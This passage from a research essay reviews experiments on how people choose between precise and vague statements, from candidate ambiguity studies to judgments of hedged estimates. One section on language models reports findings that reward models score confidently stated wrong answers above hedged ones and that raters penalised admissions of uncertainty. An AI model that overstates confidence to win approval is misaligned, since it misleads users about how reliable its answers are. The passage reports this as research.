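Whatever the reason for people's preferences, simple arithmetic connects agreement with S to a vote between S and a vaguer variant. Let a be the share of people who agree with S. Let φ be the share of these people who prefer S to the variant, and ε the share of everyone else who prefers S to the variant. The vote share of S is

aφ + (1 − a)ε

If everyone who agrees with S also prefers it to M, φ is 1 and S wins whenever a majority agrees with it. But the 20 people in the wage example who wanted £14 agreed with S and could still prefer M. φ is lower when people like them make up more of those who agree with S.

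Suppose that 60% agree with S and that nobody else prefers it to the variant, so a = 0.6 and ε = 0. Then φ must exceed 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which means that more than five in six of the people who agree with S must also prefer it to the variant. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

| Share who agree with S | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
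| 60% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Against M, ε is probably small, because most people who reject £15 want a smaller rise or none, and M leaves room for a smaller one. The main exception is a person who opposes any rise but would rather argue against a definite figure than a vague promise. Against N, ε should be even smaller, since an opponent of £15 would accept very little by agreeing to N. The share φ can also differ between the two votes.

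### A group of 100 people

The following invented group shows how S can have majority support and the most first places but still lose.

| Number of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 35 | S, M, N |
| 15 | M, S, N |
| 20 | M, N, S |
| 20 | N, M, S |
| 10 | S, N, M |

We can count the 60 people who rank S above N as agreeing with S, since they would rather have the group call for £15 than say almost nothing. This is an approximation, because a person could agree with £15 and still rank N first to keep the peace.

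S has 45 first places, against 35 for M and 20 for N. It beats N by 60 votes to 40 but loses to M by 55 to 45. M also beats N, by 70 to 30, so M is the Condorcet winner. In the formula, a is 0.6 and φ is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the required 0.83. S loses to M because the 15 people who rank the versions M, S, N agree with S but prefer the wording without a figure.

A rule that counts only first places would choose S, and a Condorcet-consistent rule would choose M.

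S can become the Condorcet winner in this group in two ways. If six of the 15 people who rank M, S, N came to prefer S to M, S would beat M by 51 votes to 49. S would win by the same margin if six of the 20 people who rank N, M, S moved M to last place, even though they would still reject S. In that case φ stays at 0.75, but ε rises from 0 to 0.15. A study that asked only the supporters of £15 which wording they prefer would miss the second route.

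## Experiments in which voters choose between precise and vague positions

Whether S beats M depends on what share of the people who agree with £15 prefer the exact figure to the looser wording, and what share of everyone else does. Political scientists have measured similar shares in experiments where people choose between a precise candidate or party and a vague one.

Election results are a poor guide to how voters respond to vagueness. As Tomz and Van Houweling point out, candidates tend to be vague in front of audiences that will forgive it, which hides any penalty for vagueness. Voters also learn more about candidates they already like, which makes clarity look more popular than it is. Experiments avoid both problems because the researcher decides which candidate is vague.

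### A point against a range

In August 2007, Tomz and Van Houweling asked a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults to choose between a precise and a vague candidate. Respondents first gave their own view on government services such as health and education, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. They then saw two candidates. One took a position at a single point on the scale, and the other covered three neighbouring points, for example by saying that services should increase without saying how much. Half of the respondents saw candidates identified only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican. Most respondents judged two or three pairs, for a total of 2,540 choices.

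The table shows how many chose the vague candidate. Distances to that candidate run to the middle of the range.

| Where the voter stands | Without party labels | With party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the precise candidate by 4 points or more | 4% | 0% |
| Closer to the precise candidate by 3 | 11% | 8% |
| Closer to the precise candidate by 2 | 12% | 6% |
| Closer to the precise candidate by 1 | 22% | 24% |
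| Equally close: precise candidate at the centre of the vague range | 32% | 50% |
| Equally close: voter midway between the two | 64% | 62% |
| Closer to the vague candidate by 1 | 79% | 72% |
| Closer to the vague candidate by 2 | 89% | 82% |
| Closer to the vague candidate by 3 | 93% | 98% |
| Closer to the vague candidate by 4 points or more | 94% | 98% |

The ten rows average 50% in both columns, and Tomz and Van Houweling conclude that vagueness does not significantly hurt candidates. But this average is weak evidence about the effect of vagueness. Each row in which the precise candidate is closer has a mirror image in which the vague one is closer, so the average would also be 50% if voters cared only about distance, or if they punished vagueness in one situation and rewarded it equally in another. The two rows with equal distances roughly fit this last pattern. Without party labels,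 they are 32% and 64%, and these opposite results nearly cancel out in their average of 48%.

### When the precise position lies inside the vague one

The row with 32% is the closest to a vote between S and M. The precise candidate's position is at the centre of the vague candidate's range, so the precise position entails the vague one, just as S entails M. Apart from their letters, the two candidates differ only in how much they commit to.

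A voter midway between the candidates, who wants services to stay as they are, might instead have to choose between a medium increase and a decrease of unknown size. The precise position is never inside the vague range, so the 64% shows how a vague statement might do against a precise statement from the opposing side of an argument. It is only weak evidence of how the vague statement would do against a more precise version of the same statement.

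The lottery model cannot easily explain the gap between the two rows. Suppose a voter is two points from both the precise candidate and the middle of the vague candidate's range. The precise candidate is certainly 2 points away, while the vague one may turn out to be 1, 2 or 3 points away. These distances are the same whether the candidates are on the same side of the voter or on opposite sides, so a voter who cares only about distance should choose the same way in both cases. But 64% of voters chose the vague candidate when they stood between the two, and only 34% did when the vague range was centred on the precise position and they stood elsewhere. The two groups of voters were not identical, because people near the ends of the scale could not be midway between two candidates, but the 30-point gap still suggests that people judge vagueness more harshly when nothing else separates the options.

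Tomz and Van Houweling are cautious about the 32% for this reason. Respondents who saw two otherwise identical candidates may have taken the description as a hint that vagueness is a fault, although the wording was meant to be neutral. They may also have given too much weight to vagueness as a sign of bad character and too little to its attractions. Some of these voters also held exactly the same position as the precise candidate, so even those who liked risk had no reason to choose the vague one.

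A quarter of the voters in that last group chose the vague candidate anyway. Mistakes probably explain only part of this, since an earlier study by Tomz and Van Houweling found an error rate of 15.5% in similar choices. They suggest that some voters see a broad position as a sign of flexibility.

Part of their caution matters less for group statements, because people who vote on S and M also see two wordings side by side that differ mainly in commitment. If this comparison draws attention to the vagueness of M, it will do so in a real vote as much as in an experiment.

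A German study did not find the same penalty. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, surveyed 1,593 eligible voters in February 2021 about parties called A and B on an 11-point scale from left to right. When the precise party stood at the centre of the other's three-point range, 51.4% chose the vague party. Among the 148 voters who shared the precise party's position, 48.6% did. The margin of error for this small group is about eight points either way, but the share is well above the American figure of 25%.

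The scales may account for some of the difference. Three points cover 43% of a seven-point scale but only 27% of an 11-point one. People can also picture the difference between a medium and a large increase in services more easily than the difference between 5 and 6 on a left-right scale. The German respondents paid attention to positions, since 84% picked the closer party when both were precise, but they may have found a spread of one point in each direction too small to matter. "A rise in the next few years" leaves much more open than that. This makes the American result the better guide to S and M, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

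These figures give values for φ and ε in the formula for the vote share of S, aφ + (1 − a)ε, if the people who "agree with S" are those who stand exactly at the precise position. In the American data without party labels, φ is 0.75 and ε is 0.66, so the precise position wins however few people agree with it. In the German data, the values are about 0.51 and 0.48, so the vote is nearly a tie at any level of agreement.

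In both studies ε is much larger than the lottery model suggests for S against M. One reason is that the vague range extended equally far in both directions. A voter who wanted fewer services than the precise candidate offered might get fewer from the vague candidate, but might equally get more. M, by contrast, mostly leaves room for a smaller rise, so people who reject £15 have a better reason to choose M.

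### Voters who change sides

An even split between a precise and a vague candidate can mean that nobody cares about vagueness, or that voters who like it and voters who dislike it cancel each other out. To tell these apart, Tomz and Van Houweling showed many respondents two versions of the same contest. One version included a vague candidate, and the other instead had a precise candidate whose position was at the middle of the vague candidate's range.

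Without party labels, when both candidates were precise, 207 respondents rejected the candidate at the midpoint and 275 chose that candidate. When that candidate became vague, 39 of the 207 (19%) switched to the candidate and 35 of the 275 (13%) switched away. The net gain from vagueness was four votes out of 482, or 0.8% (95% confidence interval −2% to 4%). With party labels, the gain was nine votes out of 429, or 2.1%. In close contests, where the distances were equal or the vague candidate was one point closer, the gains were 2.6% and 3.6%.

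These estimates exclude the case most like S and M, in which two candidates without party labels have positions with the same centre. Tomz and Van Houweling did not run the precise version of that contest because the two candidates would have been identical. The within-person result therefore confirms that vagueness does a candidate little harm when the candidates hold different positions, and it does not contradict the 32%.

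About 15% of the American respondents without party labels switched sides in one direction or the other. Tiemann found almost the same proportion among 793 voters who saw identical positions in two contests. About 7% left a party when it became vague, and about 8% joined it. Careless answers alone could produce this much switching, so it may not reflect two small groups with opposite tastes.

The American data on risk and certainty give better evidence of real differences between people. Without party labels, respondents who said they preferred to avoid risks were 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate, with a confidence interval from 1 to 18 points. Respondents who were extremely sure of their own position on services were also 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate, though that interval just includes zero. With party labels, both effects shrank to about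 5 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The direction of both effects fits the theory. The lottery model predicts that people who dislike risk will avoid M, and the guessing model predicts that supporters of £15 will prefer S if they are certain and may prefer M if they have doubts. But the 9-point effect is modest, and most of the variation in these choices came from the candidates' positions.

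### A known range and a missing position

A position with unknown limits, like N, may put people off more than a range with known limits. Economists call such unknown limits "uncertainty", as opposed to "risk".

Tiemann compared the two by describing parties in words to four groups of about 400 voters. Voters in each group chose between a moderate left party and a moderate right party. One of the parties, chosen at random, had a precise position, and the description of the other varied.

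| Description of the other party | Share choosing the precise party |
|---|---|
| Somewhere within three points of the scale | 59.8% |
| Avoided taking positions on the main issues of the campaign | 74.9% |
| Split between two camps, with the outcome still open | 70.8% |

In the fourth group both parties were precise, and 60.5% chose the one on the left. Tiemann compares this with the precise party's 59.8% share in the table and concludes that a known range makes no difference. But the precise party was equally likely to be on the left or the right, so indifferent voters would have given it about half of the votes rather than 60.5%. The 59.8% therefore suggests that people mildly dislike a range when they read about it in words. The descriptions may have encouraged this, since they presented the precise party as "clearly and credibly" placed and mentioned "some amount of unclarity" about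 its rival.

Silence and division had larger effects. Tiemann estimates from all the choices that a party with an unknown position wins less than 25% of the vote when the distances are equal, and needs an advantage of about two scale points to tie. Voters gave distance the same weight as before. Tiemann infers that they objected more to the silence or infighting than to the policies that might follow, although the experiment cannot fully separate these reasons.

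Against a precise rival, a party with a known range won 40% of the vote and a silent party won 25%. If the same pattern held for S, M and N, more people would choose M over S than would choose N over S. This fits single-peaked rankings with peaks towards the committed end, but it is weak evidence for them because different people judged the two parties and nobody had to choose between the range and silence. Some voters who rejected the range might have ranked it below silence.

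Tomz and Van Houweling also warn against extending their results to total vagueness, which they did not test. Of the 429 statements about tax levels they examined from the American debates of 2007 and 2008, 48% were precise, 41% covered three points of a seven-point scale, and only about 1% left every option open. Candidates may have avoided total vagueness because they expected voters to dislike it.

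A few studies include cases with no statement at all. *Party Policy Ambiguity*, a 2025 conference paper by Lehrer and Jäger, compares conflicting messages, vague language and avoidance of a topic. According to the abstract, the experiments support the expectations that voters prefer parties with clear positions and that some kinds of ambiguity matter more than others. The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not report whether vague language did better than avoidance, the comparison that would bear on M and N.

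According to Kaul's *Ambiguity of political parties* (2025), Lehrer's wider project on party ambiguity had published no findings by August 2025. An early impression from the project was that ambiguous statements work best when voters don't notice the ambiguity. If so, M would lose some of its appeal whenever S appears next to it on the ballot.

An American experiment by Piston and colleagues comes closest to testing three levels of commitment, since a candidate's statement could be precise, ambiguous or absent. *Too Important to Ignore* (2022), a manuscript on voters in the Netherlands, summarises their main result, that voters are much more accepting of ambiguity from a candidate of their own race. The same ambiguous statement can therefore gain or lose support depending on who makes it, so it is hard to treat the results as a ranking of the statements themselves.

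### Whether a precise rival agrees with the voter

Real parties rarely put a bracket on a scale. They are vague in sentences, and they have several ways of doing it. Nasr (2023), in *Varieties of Ambiguity*, tested four of them on around 22,000 respondents in 14 European countries, who judged one precise and one ambiguous party by their positions on European integration. The ambiguous party could be:

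- vague, as when a party promises a "sensible deal" without explaining it;
- ambivalent, which means taking both sides at once;
- inconsistent over time, or "flip-flopping";
- negative, which means attacking other parties' positions without giving its own.

Vague and ambivalent parties did better than parties that flip-flopped or attacked others. M is vague in this sense, so it avoids the kinds of ambiguity that damage a party's reputation most. A study that treats all four kinds of ambiguity as one would underestimate how well a statement like M can do.

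Nasr's other main finding, which bears more directly on a majority vote, is that ambiguity helped a party when no competitor offered a popular policy but hurt it when a competitor explicitly agreed with the voter. Applied to the minimum wage, this means that a supporter of £15 would choose S over M if both were available, while someone who rejects £15 would lean towards M.

*Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones* (2023), a conference paper by Belgian researchers, reports the same pattern in ratings of parties on nuclear power, social housing and the economy. Vaguer wording lowered a party's rating when the respondent was on the same side, and precise wording lowered it sharply when they were on opposite sides. In the formula, this means φ is high and ε is low.

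The effect of ambiguity also depended on the opponent in a study of a real candidate. *Medicare for All, Some, or None* (2021), by the political scientist Elizabeth Simas, reports a survey experiment on the unclear healthcare position Kamala Harris took as a senator running for the Democratic presidential nomination. According to the abstract, ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic opponents and harmed her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents. It also lowered her favourability relative to Donald Trump.

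Simas notes a limit of this case in LSE's *How ambiguity on healthcare may have cost Kamala Harris* (2021). Harris had rivals with clear positions on either side of her, so voters who wanted more or less public insurance could find a precise candidate who shared their view. Ambiguity might have more effect if the alternatives were also ambiguous, or if no candidate represented one of the possible outcomes.

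The same applies to a list of statements, where M is less appealing if most people can find a precise statement close to their own view. The other statements on the list could affect even a vote between S and M alone, because a person who has seen a precise statement they like may judge M more harshly.

### When people care about the issue

People may demand precision only on questions that matter to them. *Too Important to Ignore* tested this with 1,869 Dutch adults in March 2021. Respondents first divided 36 credits among six policy statements, one of which was that the minimum wage should be raised. One vote on a statement used one credit, two votes used four, and three used nine. Under this method, called quadratic voting, each extra vote on a statement takes more credits than the last, so the number of votes a person casts shows how much they care about it.

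Respondents then made ten choices between pairs of fictional candidates from real Dutch parties. Each candidate supported, opposed or was vague about each of the six policies. When respondents had bought no votes on an issue, they treated a vague candidate almost like one who agreed with them. When they had bought four or five, they treated a vague candidate as roughly midway between one who agreed and one who disagreed.

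This difference determines when a candidate should take a side. Let g be the chance that a voter picks a candidate who agrees with them on the issue, h the chance if the candidate disagrees, and k the chance if the candidate is vague. A candidate who sides with a share a of the voters has an average chance of

ag + (1 − a)h

and this is higher than k when a is greater than (k − h)/(g − h). For example, if g is 0.60, h is 0.40 and k is 0.56, a clear position needs the agreement of 80% of voters to do better than a vague one. If k falls to 0.51, it needs only 55%.

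In the Dutch data, a clear position did better than a vague statement on the least important issues only if about 80% of voters agreed with it. On the most important issues, about 55% was enough. A clear position with 60% support would therefore do worse than a vague statement on the least important issues and better on the most important ones.

Two features of the design limit what this implies for S and M. The thresholds compare average success against a random mix of opponents, so a precise candidate could pass them and still lose a direct vote against a vague one. Also, the "clear" position on the minimum wage was only that it should be raised, with no amount or date. That is a statement like M, and the vague alternative is closer to N. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether people prefer M to N than on whether they prefer S to M. On the minimum wage, the clear position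 did best because nearly all respondents supported a rise and many cared about it.

*Too Important to Ignore* gives two reasons for the effect of importance. People who care about an issue are less willing to assume that a vague candidate shares their view, and they dislike vagueness itself. The manuscript attributes about a quarter of the effect of vagueness to where respondents thought the candidate stood. The researcher measured how much people cared but did not manipulate it, so some other difference between people who care and people who do not could explain part of the pattern.

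In the guessing model, an issue's importance to a voter could raise J, the weight on informativeness, and so move the peak from N towards S. It could also raise P, if people who care about an issue have thought about it more and are surer of their answer. Either way, a group of campaigners and a random sample of the public could choose different winners from the same three wordings.

### A vague promise that leaves out the middle

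Some vague statements appeal to people who want opposite things. "The present minimum wage is wrong" could attract both those who want to double it and those who want to abolish it. *Too Important to Ignore* cites Tolvanen, Tremewan and Wagner for the view that such ambiguity does better in polarised societies. Their laboratory experiment in Vienna shows how this can happen even when voters know exactly what they want.

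The experiment had 400 participants, 240 of them voters and the rest candidates. Colours stood for political positions, with grey as the centre. In each election, six of the 15 voters were grey. The other nine were white or black, split seven to two, and nobody knew which of these colours was more common. Candidates got their colours from the same distribution. They could commit to one colour or promise "white or black", and a winner who had promised "white or black" then chose between the two. White and black voters earned 15 points if their own colour won, 8 if grey won and 5 if the opposite colour won.

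White and black voters can each infer from their own colour that it is probably the more common one, and that a vague candidate is therefore more likely to share it. If white and black candidates are equally inclined to make the vague promise, each voter should put the chance that the candidate shares their colour at about 65%. White and black voters then both expect to gain from the same promise, although one group will be disappointed.

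The points also favoured the vague promise. A white voter who cares only about expected points should prefer "white or black" to grey if the candidate has more than a 30% chance of choosing white. In Zeckhauser's terms, white and black voters each give grey a score of 30 out of 100. Because these scores total less than 100, some lottery over white and black beats grey.

Even so, many voters did not choose the vague candidate. Against a candidate who committed to grey, the vague candidate won 54% of the white and black voters when neither candidate's colour was known beforehand. The share rose to 63% when everyone knew that one candidate would always be grey. Among voters who did well on a separate test of strategic thinking, it rose from 51% to 73%. Those who voted for the grey candidate may have disliked the risk, or they may have suspected that only candidates of the opposite colour would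 make a vague promise.

If 63% of the nine voters supported the vague promise, it would get fewer than six votes from them, and a majority of 15 requires eight. Grey voters had no reason to support it, so the precise centrist position would usually have won. In theory, the lottery that the vague promise offered could beat the centrist position, and the points made this easy, but too few people trusted it. A vague statement meant to unite both ends of a real dispute may face the same difficulty, particularly if each side suspects that the other wrote it.

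### From candidates to statements

A candidate's party changes how people read vague positions. When Tomz and Van Houweling asked respondents to guess where a vague candidate really stood, people placed candidates from their own party 0.32 scale points closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They did not place candidates from the other party significantly further away. When candidates had no party label, respondents placed them hardly any closer to themselves than the middle. In the Dutch experiment, party membership made no difference to the effect of vagueness, but the respondents had just spent time weighing issues and may have thought less about parties than usual. An anonymous statement is most like a position taken by a candidate without a party label, and in the American data the vague version of a precise position did worst in that condition.

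Voters also judge character, and the silent party in Tiemann's experiment may have lost votes because it seemed evasive. A statement cannot be evasive if someone drafts several wordings and openly puts them to a vote, but the group that adopts it can still look evasive. Members who worry about this have a reason to vote for S.

Some voters may also choose a vague candidate because they want someone who can adapt to new circumstances once in office. This could be why a quarter of the Americans whose own position exactly matched the precise one still rejected it. This reason to prefer M does not apply if nobody will act on the statement.

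The small number of options is a more serious limit than any of these differences. *Is there clarity in ambiguity*, a review of 103 studies, distinguishes three ways to be ambiguous: playing down an issue, being vague about it and being inconsistent. Even experiments that include several of these usually ask people to choose between two candidates at a time, and rarely show the same person a precise, a vague and an empty version of one position.

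The American design could be extended to do this. One candidate would take a single point on the scale, a second would cover three points around it, and a third would leave the whole scale open. Each respondent would choose between the candidates in all three pairs. Anyone who preferred both the single point and the whole scale to the three-point range would have a double-peaked ranking. The answers would also show which position wins a majority in each pair.

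## Experiments on precise and hedged judgments

Vague candidates can lose votes because they look evasive or because voters fear what they will do in office. Neither concern applies to factual questions, such as how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Psychologists have used such questions to measure how much accuracy people will give up for a more precise answer.

### Narrow estimates that miss the truth

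*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the items. Respondents learned that the UN had 159 member countries and then judged which of two estimates was better, 140–150 or 50–300. Ninety percent chose 140–150, although only the wider estimate contained the true number.

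In an earlier version of the task, people judged the source of an estimate as well as the estimate itself. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, asked respondents to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides. One aide puts federal spending on education at $20–40 billion, the other puts it at $18–20 billion, and the true figure is $22.5 billion. Respondents chose the aide they would rather consult in future.

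The 1995 paper explains these choices with a score in which lower is better. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give it as

L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the estimate and g its width. The first term is the error relative to the width, so a miss counts for more when the estimate was narrow. The second term penalises width itself. Yaniv and Foster put α, the weight of that penalty, at 0.74. The narrow UN estimate then scores 3.10 and the wide one 4.15.

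The rule implies an intermediate peak whenever the midpoint is wrong. Suppose several estimates share the midpoint 145, which is 14 away from the true value.

| Estimate | Width | Contains 159? | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144–146 | 2 | No | 7.51 |
| 140–150 | 10 | No | 3.10 |
| 135–155 | 20 | No | 2.92 |
| 120–170 | 50 | Yes | 3.17 |
| 20–270 | 250 | Yes | 4.14 |

L falls until the width reaches the error divided by α, here about 19, and then rises, so preferences over width have a single peak. If the midpoint is exactly right, the error is zero and the narrowest estimate is always preferred.

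The best width is about 1.35 times the error, but an estimate has to be at least twice as wide as the error to contain the truth. So unless the midpoint is exactly right, the rule gives its best score to an estimate that narrowly misses the truth.

The single peak depends on the estimates sharing a midpoint. The estimates 143–153, 93–153 and 93–225 have different midpoints, though each contains the one before. They score 2.80, 3.63 and 3.61, so the middle one narrowly comes last. This matters for M, which mostly widens S in one direction, towards smaller rises. A rule that fits a group well also doesn't show how many individuals put a middle width last, but they could be counted from the original rankings.

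### A premium for being right

Isengildina and Mattos object that Yaniv and Foster chose the form of their 1995 rule subjectively. Isengildina and Mattos tested the rule by asking 39 students of economics and agricultural economics how much they would pay for forecasts of a share price. The rule explained about 21% of the variation in these amounts, with α at 1.46, roughly double the original value.

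The students would also pay about $4 more for a forecast that contained the final price, compared with a starting price of $30 for the forecast they saw first. The original rule has no such premium, and adding it changes the shape of preferences. For three forecasts whose midpoints are wrong by $3, the coefficients that Isengildina and Mattos estimated give values of $27.49 for a range $2 wide, $27.00 for a range $5 wide and $30.62 for a range $8 wide. Only the $8 range contains the final price. The $5 range is worth the least because it is less precise than the $2 range and still doesn't contain the final price.

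Opponents of any rise in the minimum wage are in a similar position, since S and M both exclude their view. If they judge statements as these students judged forecasts, they may hold the double-peaked ranking N, S, M. But the sample was small and the gap between the two forecasts that missed was only 49 cents, so the result is more a reason to look for such rankings among opponents than evidence that they exist.

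### The precision people choose for themselves

In another study from the 1997 paper, 44 University of Chicago students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked them. For each question they could choose among four to six levels of precision, such as a century, a decade or an exact year. The coarsest level covered the whole range, so it could not be wrong.

Students chose the coarsest option for only 16% of their answers, the second coarsest for 20%, and a finer one for the remaining 64%. Of the answers that could have been wrong, 46% contained the truth. The typical error was 0.70 times the width of the answer, close to the 0.74 at which a reader's preference peaks under the 1995 rule. People who write estimates therefore seem to balance accuracy and precision in about the same way as people who judge them.

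Asking for caution hardly changed this. Yaniv and Foster told 43 other respondents to give ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges contained it. The median respondent would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to reach 95%. In classroom demonstrations, students often say estimates this wide would be worthless.

First choices in these answers fell at several levels of commitment, and few of the peaks were at the noncommittal end. But a student who picks a decade may not know the date any more precisely, whereas a supporter of £15 who picks M has a figure in mind and leaves it out.

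### Uncertain outcomes and unsure advisers

A range leaves open what will happen, while "I'm not sure" concerns the speaker's own knowledge. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own forecast. In nine studies they then rated the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

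Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" much less favourably than confident ones. They did not penalise advisers for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or the judgment that one result was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, and most of those who had to choose preferred the adviser who included uncertainty.

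The distinction makes sense, because a forecaster can be very confident that a team has a 70% chance of winning. But one result doesn't fit it neatly. Participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", but they didn't object to "more likely", which is no more exact.

In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, to an adviser's numerical estimate. In all but one study, participants were at least slightly more likely to replace their own forecast with the adviser's when it came with the interval. But the advice still included the estimate, so the equivalent for the minimum wage would be "£15, give or take £1", which keeps the figure that M leaves out.

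Speakers can also admit the limits of their evidence without withdrawing a claim. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists who acknowledged the limitations of their work as more trustworthy and no less expert.

### How much precision a subject allows

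Readers do not want the same precision everywhere. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (*The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*)

 describes a general pattern: people prefer the most precise option they can reasonably expect in the context. They expect exact figures for a man's chance of living to a given age, but would probably distrust them for the chance of a "substantial drop" in unemployment. In financial forecasting, people found moderately imprecise forecasts more credible, which is evidence for an intermediate peak.

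The answer also depends on how researchers word the question. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment by the psychologist Karl Teigen in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it. Other participants, asked which of the two made them more sceptical, also chose the precise one. Precise claims seem to attract attention whether the question is about belief or doubt, so a study that asks only which statement is "better" could overstate the appeal of S.

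Small differences in precision have small and inconsistent effects. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers have more confidence in estimates given in finer units. But *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* compared four levels of decimal precision in more than 3,000 people and found that whole numbers were the most believable. They averaged 4.35 on a six-point scale, against 4.24 for one decimal place, and precision explained about 0.3% of the variation. All four levels are as definite as S, so the result provides little evidence about M.

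### Confident and hedged answers from language models

Developers of language models have long worried that people reward confident answers. In the usual training method, human raters choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on this method, argues that raters penalised refusals and admissions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers that began with an expression of doubt. Reward models can add their own errors, so these scores are only indirect evidence of what the raters prefer.

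Recent experiments find that readers prefer confidence, though often only slightly. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) labelled correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine as high or low confidence. Readers rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. When they later learned whether the answers were correct, trust fell further for answers labelled high confidence, but this effect was even smaller (0.11 standard deviations). Correctness had a much larger effect, changing how positively readers felt about an answer by about 2.4 standard deviations.

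Hedging has a larger effect when people must decide whether to act. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong moves when the system described them plainly. When the researchers added hedges only to the wrong moves, acceptance of those moves fell to 34%. The system could not place hedges this well by itself, and its own hedges produced no significant change. Acceptance measures whether people follow a suggestion, and a reader may value a hedge because it warns them not to follow it.

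The difference between valuing an answer and relying on it also applies to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). People generally overestimated the accuracy of model answers, and wording that expressed uncertainty could help them judge that accuracy better (UC Irvine, 2025).

Xu, Song and Lee had 156 participants play the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a model that expressed one of three levels of uncertainty. Some participants saw advice with phrases such as "I'm sure that", some saw phrases such as "It could be", and some saw plain text with neither. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with plain text, whether or not the advice was accurate.

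The averages appear to peak at the middle option, S, which is plain text with no hedge. The result therefore favours "The minimum wage should rise to £15" over both "Perhaps it should" and "It certainly should". Each participant saw only one level, so the averages cannot show whether any individual's ranking had a single peak.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) looked at the noncommittal end of the scale and found that people judged refusals to be less confident than either genuine or made-up answers. Explaining a refusal did not reliably help. But people can see an answer as unconfident without ranking it last, particularly when the alternative is false.

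Style can also hide the effect of a hedge. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gave readers a hedged and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after AI systems had passed it along many times. Readers found the AI versions of both texts more credible, and the hedged text had become more assertive. If a model polishes M more than S, people may prefer M for its prose.

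The evidence is still limited. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate confidence, with an average of 151 participants per study.

### From estimates to statements of value

The UN item has a true answer, and respondents knew it when they chose. For the minimum wage, the nearest substitute for a true answer is each respondent's own view, so "error" becomes the distance between that view and the statement.

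In the earlier group, 40 people want the wage to stay at £11, 20 want £14 and 40 want £15. If they read S as £14.50 to £15.50 and M as £11.50 to £16.50, the 1995 rule gives S a score of 1.00 and M a score of 1.19 for someone who wants £14. That person prefers S, even though only M includes their figure, and S wins by 60 votes to 40. If people instead read "£15" as a range less than about 70p wide, those 20 people switch to M, which wins by 60 to 40. We can therefore apply the rule to wages only if we know how wide a range people take a figure to mean.

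People may demand more precision in statements of value than in forecasts. Yaniv and Foster point out that a forecast earns credit for being informative at once, but earns credit for accuracy only later, when the truth is known. The truth of a group position never becomes known in this way. A government can also set a wage to the penny, so an exact wage figure doesn't look like false precision the way an exact unemployment forecast does.

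Opponents of £15, on the other hand, disagree with S as soon as they read it. Readers of a sports forecast have no such stake in the answer. They mostly want whichever advice will help them, so we can learn more from their ratings about supporters and the undecided than about opponents.

Two studies come closer to disputed questions. *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025) had 547 people talk with a language model about a controversial scientific topic. Statements with high uncertainty lowered trust in the information and its source, but people had longer conversations. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave balanced views, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Only the opposing chatbot differed significantly from the others. A balanced chatbot still presents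 definite arguments, so it is not a model of N. However, the low trust in the opposing chatbot suggests that on matters of opinion people care a good deal about whether a speaker agrees with them.

When a hedge weakens a statement's force, the evidence suggests that preference peaks at the plain statement. People who agree with £15 would probably prefer S to "We are not sure, but the minimum wage should rise to £15". When a hedge widens a statement's content, the evidence suggests that the peak is at the narrowest range people consider realistic, which could be S for someone with a settled figure and M for someone without one. Few people in these experiments chose an answer that excluded nothing when they had a better one. A group that wants to acknowledge doubt might therefore lose less support by saying "£15, give or take £1", or by adding a sentence on the limits of the evidence, than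 by dropping the figure.

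## Agreement ratings in surveys and on deliberation platforms

Surveys and deliberation platforms produce far more data on agreement than on preference. Participants usually see one statement at a time and say whether they agree with it. The results show which statements have the widest support, but a person who agrees with both S and M has not revealed which one they prefer.

### Principles and their applications

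Political theorists in the 1950s often claimed that democracy depends on near-unanimous agreement about its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested this claim in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They drew a random 1% of the registered voters in each town and asked for their views on five general principles and ten statements about particular cases.

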